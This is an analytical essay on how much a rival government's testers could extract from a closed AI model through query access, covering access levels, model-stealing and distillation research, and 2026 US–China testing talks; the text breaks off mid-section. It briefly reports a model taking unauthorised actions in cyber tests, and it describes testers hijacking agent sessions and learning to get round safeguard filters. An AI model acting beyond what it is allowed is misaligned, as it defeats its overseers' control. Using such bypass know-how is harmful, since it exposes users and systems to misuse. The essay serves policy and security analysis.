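# What a Rival Government's Testers Could Extract from an AI Model Through Query Access

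## What a government tester is given, and what can leak

Governments test whether advanced AI models can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. They usually do this through query access, which means the tester sends the model questions and tasks and studies what comes back, while the model stays on its developer's machines. Deciding whether to grant access is harder when the tester works for a rival state, for example if China asks to query an American company's closed model (one not published for download), or the United States asks to query a Chinese company's. The host country may want the rival to learn how dangerous the model is, but as little else as possible. How well it can do both depends on exactly what each query returns.

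### How a hosted model answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is fixed and often holds a hundred thousand tokens or more. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

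where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. A page of text takes several hundred rounds of this.

After the words "Take the tablets with", a model with a toy vocabulary of three tokens might give "food" a logit of 2, "water" 1 and "milk" 0. The formula turns these into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The natural logarithms of the probabilities, or logprobs, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the logprobs equal the gaps between the logits, so anyone who sees all the logprobs knows the logits except for a constant added to all of them. Someone who sees only the word "food" would have to ask the same question about 2,200 times and count the answers to estimate the 67% with a standard error of one percentage point.

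This arithmetic uses the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without limit and change it at will, and the developer cannot take them back. A query goes to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back only the output, not the weights.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Ten million tokens of test output, at roughly four characters a token, take up about forty megabytes, or one fifty-thousandth as much. That is far too little to contain the model, but the answers may still be very useful to a rival, which can benefit from a model without having its weights.

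### The levels of access

"Query access" covers quite different arrangements. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they reveal, with access to the weights at the end for comparison.

| Level | What the tester receives | What it adds to the possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Marks on an agreed test that the host runs | Little beyond the result itself |
| Text outputs | The model's final answers | Text that could serve to train another model |
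| Outputs with logprobs | Answers, plus the probabilities of some or all candidate tokens | Many more numbers per query, which carry traces of the model's internal dimensions |
| Reasoning traces | The step-by-step text the model writes before its answer | The working as well as the answer |
| Safeguards-off model | A version with refusals or misuse filters reduced | Dangerous answers, and material that ordinary customers do not get |
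| Fine-tuning access | The ability to train the hosted model further on the tester's own examples and query the result | Some control over the model's behaviour, including behaviour the developer trained it to avoid |
| The weights | The model | Everything, for good |

The order is only rough, because a host can combine the levels. It can offer a model with safeguards off but return only final answers, or offer the ordinary public model with full logprobs. Anyone judging a proposed agreement should check that it addresses each level separately, because a phrase like "access for testing" doesn't specify any of them.

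A cautious host would probably prefer scores-only access, but this requires the tester to trust the host. The tester hands over its questions and must believe that the host ran all of them on the model it sells and reported the scores honestly. Rivals usually lack that trust. The questions also reveal some of what the tester's own government knows, for example about attacks on power grids. Text outputs reduce the trust problem somewhat, because the tester can read the answers, follow up on odd ones and reword a question if the answer seems to miss its point. They do not prove that the model being tested is the one the host releases to the public.

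Each of the higher levels of access has an honest use in testing. A reasoning trace can help a tester tell a lucky guess from a real solution, or notice that the trace mentions a possible test. Testers ask for versions with fewer safeguards because a refusal shows that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have done the task. Fine-tuning lets them approximate what a determined misuser could get the model to do. A request for deep access is weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere evaluator and a would-be copier would ask for much the same things, and some government testers already get more access than paying customers do.

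### What can leak

The host could lose capabilities, architectural details and training data to the rival. The rival can copy capabilities by keeping the transcripts (the saved records of the test runs) and training its own model on them. Engineers call this distillation, with the queried model as the "teacher" and the new one as the "student". American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through ordinary customer accounts. Architectural details are facts about how the developer built the model, such as its size or the width of its internal layers. As for training data, some queries hint at whether a particular document was in the training set, and some draw out passages that the model has memorised.

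Limits on access affect each of these losses differently. Training a student model takes a lot of text, so a cap on tokens directly limits how much capability the rival can copy. A fact about architecture contains little information, and the rival needs to learn it only once, so a cap high enough for a serious evaluation may do little to protect it. The host would do better to restrict the kind of output the tester receives. How much training data leaks depends largely on which questions the tester asks.

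The study of model stealing goes back largely to Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) attacked commercial prediction services, including Amazon's. Their clearest case is logistic regression, a simple model that takes d input numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p. Undoing the conversion gives

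log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each query that returns the exact probability therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the constant). After d + 1 suitably different queries, the attacker can solve the equations and recover the whole model, so a model with 20 inputs takes 21 queries.

A large language model has hundreds of billions of unknowns or more, and they act through many layers of nonlinear computation, so the same trick does not recover all of them. But the last step is still linear. It multiplies a list of internal values by a matrix of weights to produce the logits, so a tester may be able to learn something about the architecture from them.

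Whether a theft succeeds depends on the thief's aim. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020), Matthew Jagielski and colleagues distinguished two aims that people often confuse. Accuracy is the probability that the copy correctly answers a question drawn from the task, while fidelity is the probability that it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. The strictest form of copying is functional equivalence, where the two models give the same output for every possible input.

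Suppose the original answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the copy also answers 90 correctly but misses a different ten. They are equally accurate but agree on only 80 questions. A copy with perfect fidelity would also make the original's ten mistakes. Fidelity matters to someone who wants to rehearse attacks in private, because an attack that works on a faithful copy will probably work on the original. Jagielski and colleagues also found that copies trained on a model's outputs can reach only limited fidelity, partly because training involves random choices that the copier cannot reproduce.

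A laboratory that wants a competitive product needs accuracy and has no use for the teacher model's mistakes. So even if a developer truthfully says that nobody can reconstruct its model from query outputs, that assurance covers only fidelity, not how much performance a rival could gain from the same outputs.

### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, and testing entered the talks late. At the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a planned protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In September the two sides held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times,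 2026).

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington at the end of that month produced a more formal arrangement. The two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

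In a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as Reuters reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say what the exchange would contain.

Donald Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day, Bessent singled out one AI result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The dispute over American limits on chip exports remained unresolved, and Ng (2026), in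 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

Bessent described an exchange of methods, and these accounts do not mention shared access to models. A method might be a set of test questions, a scoring rule, or a threshold above which a developer should hold a model back. Each government can apply these methods to its own companies' models without letting a rival query them. A joint test, however, could involve a rival querying those models. A proposal for "cooperation" could mean either arrangement, so assessing it requires establishing who would query whose model.

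### Why evaluations are hard to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four risks of cooperating with a rival. Joint work on safety might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It might help the rival more than the leader and so narrow the gap. It might expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. And it might give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor in a shared system.

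They then apply these four dangers to four areas of work, and judge that verification and shared protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification here means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. The parties can often restrict it to facts that both already know. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols are even easier in one respect, because the two sides can write down good practice they both already follow without any contact with anyone's AI system.

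The techniques evaluators use to discover new things about a model are valuable in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". That instruction raised performance on many tasks, and developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a way to measure progress. So exchanging methods carries some risk even without access to any model, though a smaller and different risk than a host takes by answering a rival's queries.

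Joint testing is riskier because it may require privileged access to the models themselves, which a partner could then compromise. According to the same paper, writing a benchmark together carries limited risk, and tests for false or biased content need not involve national secrets. The paper also states that difficulty is not a reason to avoid an area of cooperation.

Their ranking is a reasoned judgement rather than one based on measurements of how much any of these activities has leaked, and their discussion of evaluations leaves out distillation. The misbehaving partner they have in mind tampers with something, which hardly describes a tester who follows every rule, runs only the agreed tests and takes the transcripts home. For query access, this well-behaved tester may be the more serious concern. That concern falls under their second danger, the narrowing of the gap, and its seriousness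 depends on how much a student model can learn from the number of tokens an evaluation uses.

The Open Skies comparison carries over to query access better than their ranking might suggest. The treaty allowed the flights but limited how sharp the pictures could be. A host that lets a rival query its model can similarly choose whether to return a score, an answer, the reasoning behind the answer or the underlying probabilities, and it can choose separately for each kind of test.

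## How tester access differs from ordinary customer access

A host that lets a rival test a model gives up only what the rival could not have got as a paying customer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to users in China, but Chinese laboratories allegedly buy access through intermediaries, so a cautious host should assume that the rival can already query any model on general sale. The host's loss therefore depends on how much more access a tester gets than a customer. The best evidence on this comes from two government bodies that test models from friendly companies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both were called "AI safety institutes" until 2025.

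### What government testers have received

One of the most detailed early records dates from December 2024, when the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. The version that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one. The American team gave o1 40 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and let it try each one ten times. An attempt ended when o1 submitted the right answer or had written 100 messages, each with one command for the testers' software to run. A full run could produce up to 40,000 messages. Staff ran their evaluations, fixed problems in their setup and repeated the evaluations. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts alongside the American institute's specialists.

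The model succeeded in about 140 of 400 attempts (35%). Someone training a student model would want these successful transcripts most, but they contain solutions to only 18 of the 40 challenges. The challenges were also public, so any customer could have collected similar transcripts once OpenAI put o1 on sale.

By 2025 testers had much deeper access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what AISI received for a study of safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully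 protected, documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards, and live scores from its classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for misuse. AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had shared non-public tools and safeguard details.

Neither company's account mentions the tested model's reasoning trace, its logprobs or a query allowance. OpenAI did share some reasoning traces, but they came from its monitor models, which check conversations for misuse. These accounts don't support citing the partnerships as a precedent for giving a government a leading model's full reasoning.

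In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

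A month later Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA designates according to their cyber capabilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days end when partners get the model, so the government may see it well over a month before the public does.

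Even a close ally cannot count on such access. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI's pre-release testing. It had let AISI test the previous version, Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards off, as Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported. (AISI recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests, most of them involving Mythos 5, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards.)

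Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 12 October the administration had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), and Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Letting Chinese testers query an unreleased American model would mean giving them access that Washington was reluctant to give Britain.

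### What each privilege adds for someone training a model

| Privilege | Who has had it | What it is worth to someone training a rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | AISI and CAISI | Better answers than any on sale, until a public model catches up |
| Misuse safeguards off | AISI and CAISI | Answers on blocked subjects, but little extra general skill |
| Classifier scores and safeguard documents | AISI and CAISI | Material for copying the safeguards, or for getting round them |
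| Monitor models' reasoning traces | AISI | Examples of how to judge misuse |
| Account bans off | AISI | Freedom to send suspicious queries without losing the account |

Access with safeguards off would probably add little for most copying purposes. Anthropic's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) explains that the company sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain tasks in high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards there and goes only to vetted users. A laboratory that wants its student model to write better software or solve harder mathematics can get most of what it needs from Fable. Mythos would also provide answers that could teach the student to attack networks or work with dangerous pathogens, so the host would be giving away a dangerous ability but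 little additional commercial advantage.

"Safeguards off" can also mean at least two arrangements, so an agreement should specify which version of the model testers will get. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of developers about what they give outside evaluators, lists a model with its filters disabled separately from a "helpful-only" or base model that has had no training to refuse. With the filters disabled, testers query the same model customers use, whereas a helpful-only or base model has different weights and may behave differently on ordinary subjects too, so it can reveal something about how the developer trained the product.

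Information about the safeguards differs from other losses because the rival can use it after the test ends. A tester who learns how to get past the filters can return as an ordinary customer and get the blocked answers from the public version. AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. CAISI found a way to take control of the computer sessions that ChatGPT Agent could use, which worked about 50% of the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A rival's testers might find similar flaws and not report them.

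The institutes needed these privileges because they were helping the companies strengthen their defences. A rival that only wants to know what a model can do does not need classifier scores, design documents or the monitors' reasoning, and a host can refuse them with almost no effect on the evaluation. The host would find it harder to refuse a version without misuse filters, because even a plain test of capability requires one.

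### Public, restricted and unreleased models

Once a model is on general sale, tester access adds little to what a customer can get. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying users and software developers within days. After that, a rival tester with the ordinary filters in place would get roughly what it could buy. The one small difference is that a tester with a clean account might get fuller answers than a customer under suspicion. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can answer more cautiously when a user seems high-risk.

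Models open only to approved users fall in between. In June 2026 the US government blocked Mythos 5, then two weeks later let Anthropic supply it to "trusted" American organisations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions got access. A Chinese laboratory cannot openly buy such a model, but as long as Fable, its public twin, is on sale, testing Mythos gives the rival little beyond the answers that Fable blocks.

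That reasoning fails for a restricted model with no publicly available version. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A tester who queried such a model would see its full lead over the models on sale, in ordinary subjects as well as dangerous ones. The same is true of a model that the developer keeps entirely to itself. In both cases, the loss depends on how far ahead the model is, which the host knows but the rival may not know until it sees the first test scores.

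### What a month's early access is worth

The head start from early access matters in proportion to the share of the American lead it removes. If that lead were three months, for example, a one-month head start would remove a third of it.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory starts querying each new American model on the day it goes on sale, and matches it three months later. If the laboratory could start 30 days before the sale, it might finish 30 days sooner, cutting the lag from three months to two. Losing a third of its lead would be a serious loss for the American developer.

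But a month is an upper limit. It assumes that the laboratory spends those three months waiting for or working through the teacher's answers, and that a test supplies enough text to train on. If a chip shortage or its own research holds the laboratory back, early transcripts would save it less time. The gain also does not build up from one model to the next. A rival that got every new model a month early would stay about two months behind. The loss could exceed a month, though, if the developer starts selling the model to the public long after the test ends.

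The rival could also use the model directly during the test, without training a model of its own. Astra reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. A tester given such a model with its filters off could use it on real software and keep the flaws it found. The June order provides for a clearinghouse to find and patch flaws in American systems, but a rival with early access could search for the same flaws before they were patched. For a model this good at hacking, that risk seems to me a stronger reason to refuse early access than distillation is.

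Testing the model only after it goes on sale removes most of both risks. But the tester then learns about any danger too late to influence the release, which matters if the two governments want to warn each other in advance. A model already on sale would be enough for a first exchange, whose main purpose may be to find out whether the two sides' tests give the same results.

### Who could use the transcripts

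After the test, the host can no longer see who reads the transcripts. It is not settled who would do the testing for China, but the obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It launched in Paris in February 2025, according to Tsinghua University, one of its founders.

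CnAISDA is a network of institutions rather than a single laboratory with its own staff and premises. Its Chinese name literally means "network", according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and its official address is at Tsinghua. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists eight members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Qi Zhi Institute in Shanghai, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (through its Institute of Automation), the China Center for Information Industry Development, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

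Several of these institutions are close to the people who would want training data. The Shanghai laboratory trains the Intern family of language models, and BAAI has trained its own models, including the Aquila series. Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua.

A host might try to exclude every member that trains models, but it would then lose much of the network's testing skill. AI Frontiers names the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT as the members that evaluate AI systems for risks, and IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes safety work at both the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, looks like the safer partner because it is not known for training leading models. The Shanghai laboratory both trains and evaluates models. No published rule is known to stop a CnAISDA member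 from passing foreign test data to a colleague who trains models, or to a company. This doesn't show that anyone would do so, but it leaves the host with only the promises it negotiates.

A Chinese developer should ask the same questions about CAISI. The centre does not train commercial models, so its testers would not be passing transcripts directly to an in-house training team. But it is the American AI industry's main point of contact in government, and it is part of a department that promotes American business and administers export controls on chips. NIST says one purpose of CAISI's agreements with developers is to gain a clear view of "the state of international AI competition". Evaluators from across government may also take part in the tests, and in the o1 test they included the NSA, an intelligence agency.

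American developers have some protection. The June order makes early access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, and the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A Chinese company would want its own explicit terms, especially on sharing between agencies, because it would probably worry about the transcripts reaching American intelligence or export-control officials as well as competitors.

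### Models whose weights are already public

If the two countries gave each other's testers equal access, the United States would give up more than China. Many leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's R1, have published weights, so American testers can already examine them in full without Beijing's permission. Query access would add almost nothing except a way to check whether the company's online service behaves like the published model. Most leading American models are closed, so query access would give Chinese testers outputs they would otherwise have to pay for or could not get at all.

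An agreement letting each side query the other's best public model would therefore favour China slightly, and one covering unreleased models could favour it much more. An American laboratory that is already ahead also has less to learn from a weaker model. The asymmetry in access doesn't apply to every Chinese model, since some companies keep their strongest ones closed, and published weights don't reveal the training data or the developer's methods.

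The United States would gain most from testing Chinese open-weight models before publication. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or tighten its filters if someone finds a danger, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A Chinese developer that let American testers query an open-weight model a few weeks early would give up little, because it planned to publish the weights anyway, and it would hear about any serious danger while it could still withhold the weights.

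## Estimating how much capability a query allowance could transfer

A query allowance is the number of runs and tokens a tester may use under the terms of access, so it limits how much of the model's output the tester can keep and train on. Published experiments suggest that a few thousand well-chosen transcripts can noticeably improve a model at one kind of task, and a thorough evaluation could yield about that many. The experiments give much less reason to think that an evaluation could transfer a leading model's general ability.

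### How distillation works

Distillation has four steps: choose prompts, collect the teacher's outputs, filter them, and train the student on what is left. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a small case in *s1*. They gathered 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems, and collected a reasoning trace and solution for each from one of Google's Gemini models. They then removed failed and badly formatted responses, along with questions that the student or a smaller related model could already answer, and picked 1,000 examples covering 50 subject areas. Training a student with 32 billion weights on those examples took 26 minutes on 16 AI chips.

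A tester running an evaluation completes the first two steps and part of the third, because the evaluation involves writing prompts, collecting outputs and marking which runs succeeded. The rest happens on the tester's own computers after the test.

How much the student learns from each example depends on what the teacher returns. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match the teacher's probabilities. They computed these from the logits z with a slightly altered version of the usual formula:

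qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value evens out the probabilities. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 would change the probabilities of "food", "water" and "milk" from 67%, 24% and 9% to 51%, 31% and 19%. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

where q is the teacher's probability for each option and p is the student's, both at the same temperature. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

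This works well because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times its chance of being a carrot. So the student learns something about which things resemble each other, even from a single picture. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities.

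Commercial services don't return enough of the probabilities for this method, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and a host could withhold them from testers as well. But a copier can manage without them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation and wrote the loss for a whole output instead of a single word:

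L = −Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x)

Here x is the prompt and y runs over every text the teacher could possibly write in reply. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many such texts. It is, however, just the average of −log p(y | x) over the texts the teacher writes, so the copier can estimate it by collecting N outputs and taking their average:

L ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ)

The teacher's probabilities no longer appear in the formula, but they still affect the result because the teacher's more probable texts appear more often in the sample. The copier needs only the student's probabilities, which it computes on its own machines. Since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, this is the same next-token training that language-model developers already do.

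In their own experiments, Kim and Rush used an even cruder version, training the student model on one high-scoring translation of each sentence. In German-to-English translation, that one output held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. In English-to-German translation, this method worked better than training the student to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. Withholding logprobs may make each example less informative, but it does not prevent distillation.

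### Using the teacher as a grader

A copier can also have the teacher mark the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. A simple program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but open-ended questions need a judge, and a strong model can serve as one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used its own earlier model, V3, to compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs on which the preference was clear, so V3 made at least 264,000 judgements. DeepSeek used the pairs it kept to train a separate scoring model, which then guided the reinforcement learning.

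A grade can be as short as a single number, so a cap on output tokens restricts grading less than it restricts copying text. But a grading prompt is easy to recognise, since it contains another model's answer and an instruction to mark it. The student also changes as it trains, so a copier who wants the teacher to grade each new batch of attempts needs access for as long as training lasts. A fixed set of tests run over a few weeks offers little opportunity for this repeated grading, so the transcripts are the bigger concern in an ordinary evaluation.

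### How much gain a given amount of data has bought

Early attempts at copying models transferred little capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion weights on as much as 150 million tokens of conversation, mostly with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet on benchmarks of knowledge and coding, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse.

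The student models had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The raters had mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

Two years later, copying a model transferred more capability, partly because the student models were stronger and partly because copiers could now train on reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues' student model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, before training and 15 after training on 1,000 traces. The Gemini model that generated the traces solved 18.

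DeepSeek used far more data, training several smaller models on about 800,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6% on the same mathematics test. To check whether the student could have reached that score without a teacher, DeepSeek instead gave the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That version scored 47.0% on the mathematics test and 40.2% on a coding benchmark, where the distilled model scored 57.2%. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled model itself, but expected that doing so would improve it substantially.

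Muennighoff and colleagues list several other students of the same size, which gives a rough idea of how the gains grow with the data.

| Student | Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | None | 26.7% | No teacher |
| s1, without extra thinking time | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
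| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

The first thousand examples added about 23 points. Increasing the number to 800,000 added about 23 more, and some of that gain came from a better teacher. Sky-T1 had 17 times as much data as s1 but a weaker teacher, and it scored lower.

In the s1 experiment, which used the same teacher throughout, training on all 59,000 traces gave a score of 53.3%, while training on 1,000 traces chosen at random gave 36.7%. Selecting the right 1,000 traces apparently mattered more than adding another 58,000. These estimates are loose because the test has only 30 problems, each worth more than three points. The 95% confidence interval for the full set's score relative to that of the selected 1,000 runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

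In these experiments, most of the gain comes from the early data, so halving a query allowance would reduce the capability transferred by less than half. A cap has to be very low to prevent much of the transfer.

### Why a strong student needs fewer examples

A thousand examples are too few to teach mathematics to a model that doesn't know any. Muennighoff and colleagues think the student had already seen a lot of reasoning in the trillions of tokens of its original training, and that their examples only activated an ability it had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the result. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer, which supports this view because it means the student can't have been learning mainly from correct solutions. It seems to have learned a way of working, such as going step by step and checking for mistakes.

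The 2023 failures fit this explanation. Gudibande and colleagues found that scores improved steadily with the size of the base model but not with the amount of imitation data. Their student models had little latent ability for the examples to bring out.

The implications for a leading Chinese laboratory are less clear. Such a laboratory has strong base models, so it would need few examples to teach them a new way of working. But it also has good reasoning models already, so it has made the easy gains that s1 demonstrated. An American model used as a teacher could still pass on whatever it does better than those models, but the experiments above are little guide to how many transcripts that would take.

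A stronger teacher model does not always produce better training data. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that small models can struggle to learn from the traces of much stronger reasoners, and argues that a solution's value depends on whether the particular student can continue from its intermediate steps. Interconnects likewise reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

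Narrow skills transfer more easily than broad ability. A few thousand examples can cover most of the situations a narrow skill involves, but general ability involves far more situations than anyone could collect transcripts for. Besides their general conversations, Gudibande and colleagues collected about 6,000 short questions and answers from ChatGPT that imitated one factual quiz. The 13-billion-weight model scored 20 on the quiz before training, 27 after training on the imitation questions, and 15 after training on the general conversations instead, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

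An evaluation suite deliberately tests a few skills thoroughly, so its transcripts are best suited to teaching those same skills. This hardly matters for a mathematics test, but when the suite tests whether a model can break into computer networks, the skill that is easiest to transfer is the one both governments worry about.

### What agent transcripts are worth

Many government tests now run the model as an agent that issues a command, sees the result and decides what to do next, which produces long transcripts. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes 71,000 such transcripts of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 working on 25,000 software problems. They total about 3.5 billion tokens, an average of 49,000 each, which is roughly nine times the length of an average sample in DeepSeek's distillation set.

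Models trained on fairly small collections of transcripts have made large gains. *SWE-Dev* (2025) gathered 2,300 transcripts of correct solutions and 17,000 unchecked ones. Its 32-billion-parameter model solved 36.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, about 30 percentage points more than the model it started from. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) reports 61.7% on the same benchmark using more than 200,000 transcripts. The two projects used different methods, so the extra transcripts don't account for the whole difference. *Open-SWE-Traces* also cautions that its student models' performance remains tied to their teachers' and that the students probably inherit the teachers' systematic errors.

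Selection helps here as well. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), students trained on 1,800 carefully chosen transcripts scored up to 10.8 points higher than students trained on every run that reached a correct solution, which is the usual method. *SWE-Next* (2026) trained on 3,700 selected runs by two closed American models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

### When the host hides the reasoning

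Developers often hide a model's reasoning trace or show only a summary, and a host could do the same in a test. This makes simple copying much less effective. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion weights scored 74.9% on school mathematics problems after training on full traces, and 6.1% after training on final answers alone. (Rewriting the traces is a milder measure. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, used it to cut a larger student's AIME score from 54.2% to 46.9%.)

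Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, examined how far hiding a model's reasoning protects it. They trained a student model with 7 billion weights on R1's responses to 10,000 questions and tested it on JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

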